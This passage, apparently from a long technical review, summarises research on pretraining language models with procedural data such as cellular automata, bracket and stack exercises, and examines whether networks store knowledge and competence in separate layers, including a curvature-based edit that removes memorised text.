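| HumanEval | 1 | 6.8% | 7.5% | 6.4% |
| HumanEval | 32 | 13.9% | 13.8% | 12.8% |
| BigBench-Lite | 1 | 15.4% | 15.0% | 12.7% |
| BigBench-Lite | 4 | 25.9% | 36.5% | 33.5% |

The improvement on GSM8K is statistically significant but small, and the differences on HumanEval could be due to chance. On MBPP, another programming test, training on automata raised the score from 17.0% to 21.5% with 32 attempts per problem.

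The model's four-attempt score on BigBench-Lite rose by almost 11 points, but its one-attempt score did not improve. More varied answers can produce this pattern without better reasoning. A model with a 15% chance of getting each question right on any attempt will solve 1 − 0.85⁴ ≈ 48% of them within four attempts, while a model that always gets the same 15% right and fails the rest will stay at 15%. Starting with educational text also raised the four-attempt score by nearly 8 points, so most of the gain doesn't depend on automata.

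### Simple automata for code, complex ones for prose

Lee and colleagues also varied the gzip threshold to find out how complex the automata should be. Models later trained on web text gained most from the most complex sequences, which gzip compressed to more than half their original size, while models later trained on code gained most from sequences compressed to between 30 and 40%.

The target data differ in the same direction. Gzip shrinks code to about 32% of its original size, but web and mathematical text only to 60–70%. Programs repeat the same names, indentation and phrases with small changes, so a model can often predict the next token by finding an earlier pattern and adapting it. A simple automaton also repeats itself, so training on it gives the model practice at this. Prose has fewer exact repeats, and the model more often has to combine clues from several places, as it does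 with a complex automaton. Lee and colleagues propose that developers match the complexity of the abstract data to that of the real data.

This is a reasonable guess based on very few kinds of data. The number of possible cell states also matters, not just gzip compressibility. With 10 or 15 states, the benefit peaked at a moderate number of automata tokens. With only two, the benefit kept growing as Lee and colleagues added more tokens. Replacing most of the text with automata would require data that behaves like the two-state version.

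### Whether more text would have been a better use of computing power

Stern and colleagues repeated one of the automata experiments with a 400-million-parameter model and found a similar gain of 5.4%. But when they started training with smaller random values for the token embeddings, the model without automata improved by 9.0% and the gain from automata disappeared. They did not retune the number of automata tokens for the new settings, so a smaller gain might still be possible.

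They then tested automata and brackets on a model with 336 million parameters, choosing the best starting weights for each method. Both kinds of data helped when the model then trained on only 50 or 100 million tokens of text, but neither helped when it trained on a billion. A model that has trained on very little text can apparently learn something useful from abstract data, but it soon learns the same thing from text.

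Lee and colleagues had given every model the same amount of text, so the automata phase was extra training. Stern and colleagues also tested a fixed amount of computation, where each step on abstract data replaced a step on text. Models trained partly on abstract data never predicted text better than models trained only on text, even when only 100 million tokens of text were available and the model had to read them repeatedly. Abstract data should help most in that situation. In the largest test, which trained a model with 881 million parameters on 50 billion tokens, using automata or brackets for 1% of the tokens improved neither the model's predictions of text nor its average on 22 other tests.

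These results are hard to reconcile with those of Yamaguchi and colleagues, whose 3-billion-parameter models averaged 1.2 points higher on ten tests when trained on automata first. The two studies used different model sizes, text and tests. Stern and colleagues point out that neither Yamaguchi's team nor earlier researchers varied the starting weights, so part of the gain may come from a weak baseline. Nobody has yet run the 3-billion-parameter experiment with several kinds of starting weights.

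### Sorting, copying and removing duplicates

Automata are elaborate compared with some of the data that Jiang and colleagues used. Besides brackets and stacks, they generated short exercises in which the model reads a list and writes a changed version of it:

| Exercise | Example |
|---|---|
| Copy the list | `1 2 3 \| 1 2 3` |
| Reverse it | `1 2 3 \| 3 2 1` |
| Sort it | `3 1 2 \| 1 2 3` |
| Remove duplicates | `1 2 2 \| 1 2` |
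| Merge two lists without duplicates | `1 2 \| 2 3 \| 1 2 3` |
| Delete a given item | `1 2 3 \| 2 \| 1 3` |

They also used rule 110, a one-row automaton like rules 15, 30 and 54 described earlier. The loss counted only the output, so the model did not have to predict the random starting list.

Jiang and colleagues tested what each exercise teaches by training tiny two-layer transformers on one exercise and then on another task. In the recall task, the model sees 30 markers, each followed by a value, then sees one of the markers again and has to give its value. Accuracy was about 10% without a prior exercise and 98% after training on nested brackets.

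| Task | No first phase | Best procedural data | The same data, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall a value | 11% | 98% (nested brackets) | 10% |
| Add five-digit numbers | 59% | 88% (nested brackets) | 52% |
| Add ten-digit numbers written backwards | 76% | 91% (rule 110) | 65% |
| Multiply five-digit numbers | 43% | 64% (merging lists) | 48% |
| Sort ten numbers | 83% | 99% (nested brackets) | 70% |

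In the control on the right, shuffling removes nearly all the benefit, so the gains can't come merely from some early training or from practice with sequences of a certain length. The best data also depended on the task. After training on list reversal, for instance, the model's sorting accuracy fell from 83% to 17%.

Jiang and colleagues then trained models of about 124 million parameters on real data. A model that started with procedural data reached the usual final loss with 55% of the usual web text, 67% of the code, or 86% of the mathematics problems. For web text, 2.1 million procedural tokens replaced about 295 million tokens of text, or about 140 for each procedural token. That ratio somewhat overstates the benefit of procedural data, because its sequences are short and the model takes many training steps to get through a million tokens.

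The savings were smaller at larger scale. With 1.3 billion parameters, the model needed 66% of the text and 75% of the code after training on 82 million procedural tokens. When it trained on the full amount of text instead, procedural data reduced its perplexity from 28.8 to 27.3. The model also scored 75.5% on BLiMP, the grammar test, compared with 73.2% without the first phase. The procedural data was the list-merging exercise, which has nothing to do with grammar, yet the 2.3-point gain on BLiMP was larger than the 0.8 points that Hu and colleagues had obtained from brackets.

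Even at equal loss, the model that read less text may know fewer facts. Testing both models on the same factual questions would help settle this.

### An earlier attempt to do without text

Wu, Li and Liang (2022), in *Insights into Pre-training via Simpler Synthetic Tasks*, had already tried some of these exercises in a more radical way. Jiang and colleagues use procedural data before text, but Wu and colleagues used it instead of text. They trained a model with 60 million parameters on a single exercise and then fine-tuned it on six tasks, including summarising news, answering questions about a passage, and translating Java into C#. They measured how much of the benefit of text pretraining each exercise provided:

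share of benefit = (score after exercise − score with random weights) / (score after text − score with random weights)

Training a model to remove duplicates provided 65% of the benefit on average, and even training it simply to copy provided 46%. The most sophisticated data, a set of logical puzzles called LIME, provided only 67%. Wu and colleagues recovered 39% without transferring any learned pattern, by giving new random weights the same average and spread as the trained ones.

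These figures are high partly because of the choice of tasks. Learning to remove duplicates provided 82% of the benefit for summarising articles, where most of the information the model needs is in the article, and 52% for answering questions about a passage. None of the six tasks required recalling facts from memory, which a model that has never seen text could not do.

Procedural data did not save computation either. Training for 10,000 steps on Wikipedia gave the model 77% of the benefit of full text pretraining. The same number of steps on the task of removing duplicates gave 65%, and 30,000 steps on LIME gave 67%. Four years later, Stern and colleagues reached much the same conclusion with larger models.

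### Too much practice

Removing duplicates is also the exercise that lowered test scores for Yamaguchi and colleagues, although Wu and colleagues and Jiang and colleagues had found it among the most useful. The three groups used models of very different sizes, but the amount of training on abstract data may matter more. Yamaguchi and colleagues trained on about a billion tokens of it (500 steps of 2.1 million tokens), while Jiang and colleagues used at most 20 million in their smaller models.

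Jiang and colleagues found that training a model to remove duplicates helps most if it stops before the model has mastered the exercise. Past that point, further practice makes the model worse at learning from text. Merging lists showed the same pattern, while sorting kept helping as the model got better at it. A billion tokens of an easy exercise could well be far too many, though nobody has tested this explanation directly. If it is right, developers can't make up for a lack of text simply by generating more of the same simple data.

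Mixing tasks may work better than training on one. Jiang and colleagues got lower perplexity from some mixtures of removing duplicates and merging lists than from the same number of tokens of either task alone.

### Noisy text, images and molecules

Random networks can also produce useful data without a grid. In *Synthetic Pre-Pre-Training Improves Language Model Robustness to Noisy Pre-Training Data*, Guo, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested whether such data prepares a model for the junk in web text. They generated sequences with 1,000 small recurrent networks, each of which repeatedly picks a token and updates its memory. To imitate the junk, they replaced some of the text sequences with random tokens.

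A billion-parameter model that first trained on 65 million tokens from these networks needed 49% less text to reach the usual loss when there was 15% junk in the data. Extra clean web text in the first phase helped only slightly. In smaller models, the gain grew as Guo and colleagues added more junk.

They also generated control data that matched how often single tokens, pairs or triples appeared in the networks' output, but had none of the longer patterns. This data brought almost no benefit. Variety mattered here too. Sequences from one or ten networks helped little, while those from a hundred or more worked. Very large networks did not help, probably because their output was too complicated for the model to learn.

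Guo and colleagues measured how the attention layers treated the junk. A model without a first phase increasingly used random tokens to predict other random tokens, even though there was no pattern to find. The model that had started with the recurrent networks gradually stopped doing this. At the start of training on text, it paid more attention to the junk than the other model did, so it had not learned to ignore junk beforehand.

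The benefits extend to images. *Can You Learn to See Without Images?* (2025) describes transformers trained on strings from formal grammars before any images. They learned to classify images faster and more accurately, and the advantage remained after further training on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Grammar strings contain nothing about edges, colours or objects, so whatever carried over must be very general.

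The evidence from chemistry is more mixed. In *Procedural Pretraining for Molecular Property Prediction*, Friedemann, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained a model that reads molecules as strings of letters and symbols. They trained it first on one of five kinds of procedural data, then on 250,000 molecules, and finally on a small dataset of measured properties. Starting with sequence reversal cut the error by 4.8% in predicting how readily a substance dissolves in fat. Using 100 million molecules instead of 250,000, with no procedural data, cut it by 5.4%.

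That is a striking gain from a simple exercise, but it is the best of 15 results, one for each combination of five kinds of data and three properties. Automata brought no clear benefit for any of the three properties, and most kinds of procedural data made predictions worse on the smallest dataset, with only 642 molecules. As before, shuffling removed the gains. In runs without the 250,000 molecules, the benefit of brackets was larger when there were fewer measured molecules, much as Stern and colleagues found with small amounts of text.

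### How far the experiments go

The largest test of automata is the 3-billion-parameter model that Lee and colleagues trained on 98 billion tokens. Yamaguchi and colleagues tested models of up to 7 billion parameters, but with brackets rather than automata and on only 75.5 billion tokens of text. Llama 3.1 405B, which came out in 2024, has 135 times as many parameters as the largest automata model and trained on more than 150 times as much text. These experiments cannot represent the leading models of 2026.

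Within the tested range, the results differ on whether the benefit grows or shrinks with scale. On educational web text, the gain from automata grew from 4% at 1.6 billion parameters to 6% at 3 billion. On another web corpus, it was 8.6% at 400 million parameters and 5.8% at 3 billion. The share of text that Jiang and colleagues could save shrank from 45% to 34% as their models grew. Stern and colleagues fitted curves to their results at three compute levels and found no sign that any kind of abstract data would overtake text at larger scale.

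## Whether abstract data teaches a general ability or specific skills

When abstract data lowers a model's loss on text, the loss doesn't show what the model has learned. The data may teach general competence, in which case many kinds of task should improve and the choice of exercise shouldn't matter much. It may instead teach particular operations, such as finding an earlier token, and help only with tasks that use them. Or it may just leave the weights in a state from which gradient descent works better, in which case almost any exercise should help, and so should random weights of the right size.

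### A stack before text

Shinnick and colleagues tried to separate these explanations with the stack task. Here is a short example:

`4 7 P 2 9 P 5 | 5 2 4`

As before, P removes the top item. The table shows the example token by token, beside the queue version, where P removes the oldest item.

| Token | Stack, top item first | Queue, oldest item first |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 7 | 7 4 | 4 7 |
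| P | 4 | 7 |
| 2 | 2 4 | 7 2 |
| 9 | 9 2 4 | 7 2 9 |
| P | 2 4 | 2 9 |
| 5 | 5 2 4 | 2 9 5 |

The real sequences have 128 tokens before the bar, and only the list after the bar counts towards the loss. Shinnick and colleagues trained models with 135 million and 360 million parameters on this task, and then on 2.7 and 7.2 billion tokens of educational web text. The stack phase added about 1% more tokens. They chose the learning rate and other settings to suit a model trained on text alone, so the comparison, if anything, favours that model.

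They then fine-tuned each model on about 20,000 questions from one of three datasets of multi-hop questions, which take several steps to answer. A simple example is "In which country was the director of this film born?" The prompt includes paragraphs that contain the necessary facts, so the model mainly has to find and combine them. It must answer without writing out its reasoning.

The score, F1, measures how far the words of the model's answer overlap with those of the right one. Suppose the right answer is "New South Wales" and the model answers "South Wales". All of its words are correct, but it has given only two of the three, so

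F1 = 2 × (1 × 2/3) / (1 + 2/3) = 0.8

or 80 points out of 100. The smaller models scored as follows:

| Dataset | Text only | Stack, then text | Text, then stack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 38.1 | 42.0 | 37.9 |
| HotpotQA | 41.3 | 43.5 | 40.6 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 50.4 | 51.2 | 50.0 |

Starting with the stack raised the score on MuSiQue by 3.9 points. The larger model also improved on MuSiQue and HotpotQA but stayed about the same on 2WikiMultiHopQA. The larger model's results come from one pretraining run, compared with three for the smaller model.

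The stack left the smaller model's loss on text about the same and made the larger model's slightly worse. Cheng and colleagues had found a similar mismatch between perplexity and ability. Their models that started with proofs had the same perplexity as those that started with brackets, but different scores on language tasks. Someone who judged abstract data by loss alone would miss these differences.

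### Chains but not comparisons

The datasets label their questions by type. In a chained question, the model needs one answer before it can find the next. In the example above, it must identify the director before it can look for a birthplace. Other questions require two separate facts, such as when the model must decide which of two directors was born earlier.

In all three datasets, starting with the stack improved the score on every question type that is mainly a chain. It had no consistent effect on questions that combine or compare separate facts, and the score on one such type in MuSiQue fell slightly. If the stack had taught general competence, scores on those questions should have improved too.

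Shinnick and colleagues found the same effect on an artificial task called DEPO. Ten items form a circle, and the model sees the ten links between neighbours in random order. It must name the item a given number of steps after another. If the links include `a b`, `b c` and `c d`, the item three steps after `a` is `d`. Small four-layer models whose training began with the stack became nearly perfect at up to four steps. Models trained only on text before this task couldn't reliably do four steps.

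### A queue instead of a stack

Models trained on the queue version in the first phase reached about the same loss on text as the others, but they did worse on the multi-hop questions than models with no first phase.

Shinnick and colleagues don't explain why the queue fails, but a model can take a shortcut on any queue string by counting the Ps, skipping that many numbers and copying the rest. The example has two Ps, so the answer is all the numbers except the first two. With a stack, the model has to work out which number each P removes, much as it has to match each closing bracket with an opening one.

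In another version, the stack worked normally but the remaining items appeared in random order. This kept most of the benefit, with scores close to the original task's on HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA and a little lower on MuSiQue. Keeping track of which items are left therefore seems to matter more than listing them in the right order.

The queue is a strong control because it uses the same strings and the same amount of training. If early practice of any kind made later training easier, the queue should have helped. Even if the queue was too easy to teach general competence, that would not explain why the stack helped with chains but not with comparisons.

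### Why the stack has to come first

Shinnick and colleagues also moved the stack phase to different points in the text training. It helped most at the start, less when they inserted it a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through, and not at all at the end.

They tried three learning rates for the stack phase at the end. The rate they had used at the start cut the MuSiQue score from 38.1 to 23.6, presumably because the new training overwrote much of what the model had learned from text. A rate ten times lower did little damage but didn't help. The table's last column shows the scores for this lower rate. Extra stack phases during the text training, on top of the one at the start, raised scores on two of the datasets and lowered them on MuSiQue.

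This fits poorly with the idea that the stack gives a model a finished skill, since such a skill should be useful whenever the model acquires it. The early practice more likely changes what the model later learns from text. The effect lasted throughout the text training. The model that had started with the stack did better at every checkpoint that Shinnick and colleagues fine-tuned.

Stern and colleagues give another reason to doubt that models retain the exercise itself. In their experiments with other abstract data, models forgot what they had learned about that data once they began training on text. Mixing the abstract data into the text prevented this but did not significantly improve predictions of text. These results are compatible with those of Shinnick and colleagues, because an exercise can change how a model learns even if the model later forgets how to do it. Stern and colleagues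 judged their models by loss, grammar and a set of general tests, which might not reveal a gain on chained questions.

The stack seems to make later learning easier, but only for certain skills. Its effect is therefore somewhere between teaching an operation and providing a better starting point.

### Controls for a better starting point

How well a network learns depends heavily on the size of its starting weights. Pretraining on any data changes that size, so researchers have used several controls to measure how much of the benefit of abstract data comes from that change.

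Jiang and colleagues shuffled the weights within each layer of models trained on procedural data, then trained the models on a new task. Shuffling, which keeps every value but destroys the arrangement, removed the gains on recall and arithmetic and part of the gain on sorting. Adding random noise instead reduced the gains gradually. The size of the weights therefore can't explain the improvement in recall or arithmetic, though these experiments used very small models.

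The results for language are less clear. *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* reports a similar test in which shuffling the pretrained weights removed only some of their benefit for predicting text. At least in small models, part of the improvement on text probably comes from the sizes of the weights, which shuffling preserves.

Shinnick and colleagues ran two such controls on DEPO, one with the weights from stack training shuffled and one with new random weights that had the same average and spread. Both helped a little, but accuracy stayed far below the almost perfect level reached with the intact weights, especially over several steps. They did not run these controls on the multi-hop questions in English, where the queue provides the best evidence.

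Jiang and colleagues also tested whether procedural data helps only by making attention more selective. Each attention layer contains several heads, which choose separately which tokens to draw on. The selectivity of a head can be measured by its entropy,

H = −Σ p ln p

where p is the share of attention that each token receives. In a model trained on the stack and then on the recall task, five of the eight heads had an entropy of about 0.8. That corresponds to dividing attention equally among about two tokens. The other three had an entropy of about 3, or roughly twenty tokens.

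Copying only the three most selective heads into a new model helped as much as copying all the attention layers, and sometimes more. Copying the three least selective heads did not help. Jiang and colleagues then trained a new model on the recall task with a penalty that pushed three of its heads towards an entropy of 0.8. This model did much worse than the one with heads from stack training, so a head has to focus on the right token, not just be made to focus.

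Lee and colleagues ran a control on ordinary web text, using models with 400 million parameters:

| Starting weights | Final perplexity on web text |
|---|---|
| Ordinary random weights | 17.83 |
| Random weights with attention patterns designed by hand | 17.81 |
| Random weights with the simple statistics of automata-trained weights | 17.77 |
| Weights trained on automata | 16.32 |

Copying the statistics recovered only about 4% of the improvement ((17.83 − 17.77) / (17.83 − 16.32)). The designed patterns, which imitate ones that often appear in trained transformers, recovered even less. So neither the statistics of the trained weights nor one well-known way of preparing attention layers can account for the gain.

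This need not contradict Stern and colleagues, who made the automata gain disappear by starting with smaller token embeddings. Lee and colleagues tested whether simpler starting weights could match the automata, while Stern and colleagues tested whether the automata still helped once the ordinary model had a better start. Automata training may arrange the weights in a complicated way that helps a model cope with badly scaled embeddings. Shuffling the weights would then destroy the benefit, even though the automata had only made the model easier to train.

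The controls therefore rule out several simple versions of the better-start explanation, but not all of them. It is still a serious possibility for the improvement in text prediction. It explains the stack result less well, because the loss did not improve and the queue did not help. But Shinnick and colleagues kept the token embeddings from the stack phase and did not vary the starting scale of the ordinary model. Repeating their experiment with smaller starting embeddings would be a useful check.

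### What one exercise does to several skills

If abstract data taught general competence, a good exercise should help with most tasks. The tests that Jiang and colleagues ran on small models bear on this most directly when read by exercise instead of by task:

| First exercise | Recall a value | Add five-digit numbers | Add ten-digit numbers written backwards | Sort ten numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
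| None | 11% | 59% | 76% | 83% |
| Stack | 55% | 62% | 35% | 21% |
| Removing duplicates | 19% | 53% | 45% | 94% |
| Rule 110 | 11% | 70% | 91% | 77% |
| Nested brackets, 4 types | 98% | 53% | 36% | 56% |
| Nested brackets, 16 types | 97% | 88% | 84% | 96% |

Most exercises helped with some tasks and made others harder to learn. The stack exercise improved recall but cut sorting accuracy from 83% to 21%. A general ability to learn or reason should not make other tasks harder to learn.

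The last row is the best evidence for a more general ability. Training on 16 types of bracket raised the average score on each of the four tasks, although results for adding numbers backwards varied so much between runs that the gain may be chance. It did not help with multiplying five-digit numbers, which the table leaves out. With only 4 types of bracket, the models did worse than untrained ones on three of the four tasks.

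Larger models show broad gains too. Yamaguchi and colleagues grouped their ten tests into reading comprehension, science, common sense and predicting a passage's last word. Training on brackets improved scores in each group for at least 9 of the 12 combinations of model size and corpus. The most consistent gains were on two tests of reading and common sense that depend on the preceding passage, which fits their view that brackets teach a model to look back at earlier text.

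A specific operation can therefore produce broad gains if many tasks use it. But learning to look back doesn't teach a model to choose a good hypothesis or notice an absurd result.

Lee and colleagues found direct signs of such an operation in models trained on automata. They looked for *induction heads*, attention heads that help a model continue a repeated pattern. If B followed A earlier in the text and A appears again, an induction head attends to B, so the model can predict it. They gave the models random sequences that repeated and others that did not, and counted a head if repetition increased its attention to the correct token more than it did for 99% of the heads in untrained models.

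By this measure, the automata-trained models had 22 times as many such heads as untrained ones. This confirms that automata can teach a reusable operation before a model has seen any text. But it doesn't show that automata teach it better than text, because Lee and colleagues compared these models with untrained ones.

The tests of individual skills favour the view that abstract data teaches particular operations, or prepares a model to learn them. The evidence is good for recall and for following chains in small models, but weaker for larger models, on which nobody has repeated the stack experiment. Friedemann and colleagues still think a more general change in how a model learns is possible, alongside a match between the abstract data and the later task. But so far the gains have depended too much on the exercise and the task for a general change to explain them fully.

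### How far training without text can go

Most of the language models above trained on text after the abstract data. Lee and colleagues also tested a model on web text while it was training only on automata. Because the model had no tokens for words, they replaced each distinct word token in a passage with an automata token. This kept the pattern of repeated words but gave the model no information about what the words meant.

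The automata-trained model's predictions of text improved a little at first, then got worse as training continued. A text model tested on automata showed the same pattern. Models evidently learn some of the same things from both kinds of data early in training, but after that, getting better at automata no longer helps with text.

Generated data can be much more useful in a closed domain, where the inputs have a fixed form and success is easy to define. For example, Jiang and colleagues cite an image model first trained on altered copies of a single fractal, a pattern that repeats at different scales. After fine-tuning on real images, it matched models first trained on ImageNet.

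*Time series*, or measurements taken over time, provide another example. *Structure, Dimensionality, and Distribution Shape* (2026) describes a generator that controls how strongly artificial signals depend on each other, how many independent patterns they contain, and how their values are distributed. The researchers used it to pretrain a model for recordings of brain cells. After fine-tuning on real data, this model scored 0.407, compared with 0.386 for one pretrained on the full set of real recordings. On a standard collection of time-series tasks, pretraining on generated data worked as well as pretraining on the same amount of real data, and using more generated data worked better.

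Which properties mattered depended on how the researchers scaled the input. Changing only the scaling altered the measured effect of the distribution of values by a factor of 5.3. As with the token embeddings, a technical choice can determine whether a kind of artificial data seems useful.

TabPFN goes further, because in its original form it needs no training on real data. It is a transformer that predicts missing values in tables, trained on millions of artificial tables generated from random rules. A user inputs a real table, and the model uses the complete rows as examples to fill in the gaps. This works well on small tables because artificial tables can cover many of the relationships found in real ones, and the user supplies the facts.

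Small recursive networks, which apply the same few layers repeatedly to improve an answer, do something similar for puzzles. With only a few million parameters, they can solve many of the easier puzzles in ARC, a test in which the solver must infer a rule from pairs of coloured grids. They train on the puzzles and altered copies of them, without any text. However, people designed the puzzles, so the data is not purely procedural.

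None of these systems can hold a conversation or explain its answer in English. TabPFN can find a pattern in a table of patients without any knowledge of what a patient is, and a puzzle network can only fill in grids. Their success shows that a model can infer rules from examples without being trained on text, but not that the same approach would work for open-ended tasks, where the user may not supply the relevant facts or state the goal clearly.

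To train a general assistant this way, a developer would need a generator that covers the operations people use in all their work, and would still have to supply the methods and facts of each subject. None of the groups discussed here has produced a generally capable model from procedural data alone. Most were trying to make training on text more efficient, so their results don't show whether a serious attempt would fail.

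## Whether knowledge and competence are stored in different parts of a network

Developers who can't build competence without text could instead train a model on ordinary text and then delete the parts that hold the knowledge. This might produce Karpathy's cognitive core, or a public model without dangerous knowledge of biology, but only if a network stores knowledge and competence in different places.

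In a transformer, copying a name or matching a bracket depends largely on the attention layers, while many researchers believe that the MLP layers hold most of the model's facts. If so, training on brackets or automata, which contain no facts about the world, should mainly improve the attention layers.

### Keeping some layers and resetting others

Researchers use *selective transfer* to test whether knowledge and competence are stored in different parts of a network. They train a model on abstract data, keep the weights of some layers, such as the attention layers, and give the rest new random weights. They then train this partly reset model on the next task and compare it with one that kept all its weights and one that started from scratch. If the partly reset model shows most of the improvement that comes from keeping all the weights, the kept layers must hold most of what was useful.

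Jiang and colleagues tried this with their tiny models on the recall task, where a model has to give the value that followed a marker. Models with no prior exercise scored 11%.

| First exercise | All weights kept | Only attention kept | Only MLP kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying a list | 19% | 99% | 7% |
| Removing duplicates | 19% | 89% | 8% |
| Stack | 55% | 99% | 7% |
| Nested brackets, 4 types | 98% | 12% | 9% |

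Training on copying prepared the attention layers almost perfectly for recall, but the rest of the network interfered. After training on nested brackets, the whole network was almost perfect at recall, but neither kind of layer helped on its own. The useful structure evidently spanned both kinds, so even in a two-layer model an operation need not be confined to one kind of layer.

The harm from an exercise is just as hard to locate. Stack training cut sorting accuracy from 83% to 21%. Models that kept only the attention weights scored 78%, and models that kept only the MLP weights scored 71%. Most of the damage disappeared either way, so neither kind of layer caused it alone.

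Jiang and colleagues also built a model by combining attention layers from a model trained to remove duplicates with MLP layers from one trained on rule 110. They then trained it separately on recall, sorting and two kinds of addition. It averaged 89% across these tasks, compared with 57% for models trained from scratch. Layers trained on different tasks can evidently work together after further training, at least in models of this size.

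### Opposite results on prose

The results for larger models contradict each other. Lee and colleagues reset different parts of their automata-trained models before training them on text or code. Resetting the attention layers hurt performance the most on both. Resetting the MLP layers and the normalisation layers, which keep the vectors at a steady scale, improved performance on web text but made almost no difference on code.

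For prose, by contrast, Jiang and colleagues found that keeping only the MLP weights worked better than keeping only the attention weights or keeping everything. A model that kept only the MLP weights needed 42% of the usual web text to reach the usual loss, compared with 55% for a model that kept all its weights. They call this intriguing, since procedural data has no facts for the MLP layers to store.

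| | Lee and colleagues | Jiang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract data | 164 million tokens of automata, with a new rule for each sequence | Up to 20 million tokens of short exercises, such as sorting, with one rule per dataset |
| Model size | 1.6 billion parameters in most experiments | About 124 million parameters |
| Prose | 9 billion tokens of web text | 15 million tokens of Wikipedia, or 655 million of web text |
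| Code | 13 billion tokens, with comments | 105 million tokens without comments, or 1 billion with them |
| Method | Reset some layers and keep the others | Keep one kind of layer and reset the others |
| Most useful for prose | Attention | MLP |
| Most useful for code | Attention | Attention for code without comments, all layers for code with them |

The two methods overlap, since resetting attention while keeping the MLP layers is nearly the same as keeping only the MLP layers. The disagreement about web text must therefore come from something other than the difference in method.

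The abstract data is one possible explanation. While a model learns to infer the rules of automata, its MLP layers may also learn what automata grids tend to look like, which is useless for English. A list exercise has one rule and about a hundred symbols, so it offers less of this kind of detail to learn. The automata models also trained on at least eight times as many abstract tokens, which gave their MLP layers more time to specialise.

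The amount of text may also matter, since a head start in the MLP layers could show up after 655 million tokens and vanish by 9 billion. Part of the head start may come from the size of the weights rather than their arrangement. When Stern and colleagues changed the scale of the starting weights, the gain from automata disappeared. Jiang and colleagues ruled out weight size as the explanation for some tasks in tiny models, but not for prose. Shuffling the MLP weights before training on web text would test this explanation.

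On code, the groups mostly agree that attention matters, but they differ over whether the MLP layers help when the code has comments, which are partly English. Lee and colleagues suggest that attention learns general ways of tracking dependencies and inferring rules, while MLP layers store patterns specific to a subject. That division is too simple, because the groups' results on prose conflict. Even if attention mattered more in every experiment, the results would show only where a network keeps what it learned from abstract data, not where it later stores facts.

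### What attention heads carry over

Induction heads, which are attention heads that help a model continue a repeated pattern, are a good example of competence without knowledge. If a story mentions "Captain Vell" and the word "Captain" appears again a page later, an induction head helps the model predict "Vell", even though the name is invented and the model couldn't have learned it in training.

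Lee and colleagues set the threshold for such heads so that 1% of the heads in untrained models pass it. The 22-fold increase after automata training means that about 22% pass, or roughly 170 of the 768 heads in each model. The threshold is presumably low, because untrained heads have not learned to respond to repetition. The test also measured only whether a head attends to the right place, not whether the model copies what is there.

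Attention patterns from the first phase can also last through training on text. Lee and colleagues found that a model trained first on automata and then on text attended to nearby tokens in its early layers and distant tokens in its later layers. A model that started on text had the opposite order.

Hu and colleagues tested whether a model still depends on such heads for grammar. They trained a model on crossing brackets, then searched for the half of its attention heads that mattered most for predicting brackets. Next, they trained the complete model on web text. They then disabled half the heads by replacing each one's output with its average, and measured what the model could still do.

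The model predicted text better and scored higher on BLiMP, the grammar test, when it kept the bracket heads than when it kept the other half of its heads or a random half. So the model had gone on using the bracket heads for English. With only these heads, it still did worse than with all of them. Scores on word forms, such as irregular plurals, fell much more than scores on syntax and meaning, so word forms depend more on heads outside the bracket half.

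Yet bracket training had also improved the scores on word forms. Hu and colleagues call this a second-order effect, meaning that practice with structure helped the model learn something it stores mostly in other heads. If that is right, deleting the bracket heads from a finished model would not remove all the benefits of bracket training. The experiment did not alter the MLP layers, so it can't settle the conflict over prose.

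### Separating weights by how many texts use them

A network might also store knowledge and competence separately within a single layer. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire looked for this separation inside MLP layers in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025).

The method uses the curvature of the loss. A direction is a way of changing many of a trained model's weights at once in fixed proportions. It has high curvature if the loss curves sharply upwards when the weights shift slightly along it, and it is flat if the loss barely changes.

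For a single memorised passage, some directions are very sharp, because a tiny shift along them is enough to stop the model from reciting the passage correctly. But these directions differ from passage to passage. Suppose that a shift in one direction adds 2 to the loss on one text in 10,000 and nothing to the loss on the others. The average loss rises by 0.0002. If a shift in another direction adds 0.05 to the loss on every text, the average rises 250 times as much. The average loss over many texts therefore looks flat in directions that affect only a few texts and curved in those that affect most of them.

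Calculating all of this curvature exactly would take far too long. Merullo and colleagues estimate it for one weight matrix at a time from about 20 million tokens of training text. They record the inputs that reach the matrix and how strongly each of its outputs affects the loss. They then write the matrix W as a sum of simple components:

W = Σ cᵢⱼ uᵢvⱼᵀ, where the curvature of component (i, j) ≈ λᵢ × μⱼ

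Here vⱼ is an input pattern, and μⱼ measures how strongly it appears in the sample. The output pattern is uᵢ, and λᵢ measures how much the loss responds to it. The number cᵢⱼ is the weight of the pair uᵢ and vⱼ in the matrix. A component has high curvature if its input pattern is common and the loss responds strongly to its output pattern. In three MLP layers of the open model OLMo-2 7B, Merullo and colleagues kept the highest-curvature components that together made up 60% of the total curvature and set the rest to zero.

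The original model could recite 99.9% of a set of memorised passages exactly, and the edited model could recite 3.4%. On famous quotations, which the researchers had not used for the edit, the figure fell from 99.9% to 16%. A rival method, which trains on a list of passages to forget, left it at 60%. The edit had a cost, as perplexity on ordinary text rose from 19.0 to 22.8. The effect on other tasks varied widely:

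| Kind of task | Share of the original score that remained |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the source text in the prompt | 93–99% |
| Factual questions answered from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics with a lot of arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised passages | 3–16% |

The edited model kept its logical ability and got worse at factual recall, as someone hoping for a cognitive core would want. But it got even worse at arithmetic, which people usually think of as a skill. On a problem about the total number of sheep in three cities, it wrote the same steps as the original model and correctly found 20, 80 and 160 sheep, but gave the total as 220 instead of 260. Its score on a set of harder mathematics questions fell from 23.4% to 15.8%, while its score on computer science questions from the same test stayed at about 26%.

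Merullo and colleagues offer two explanations. The model may have memorised many sums, or it may calculate with precise mechanisms that it uses for little else. Goodfire's *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature*, a less technical account of the work, compares this to the way people rely on multiplication tables for mental arithmetic.

The edit also damaged some kinds of fact more than others. Accuracy on the chief executives of companies fell by 78%, while accuracy on the largest cities of countries changed by only a few points. In general, the edit did the most damage to the kinds of fact that training text mentions least. The edited model also did well on a test of common sense, which relies on facts that many texts take for granted. The damage therefore seems to depend on how widely the model uses something, not on whether it is a fact or a skill.

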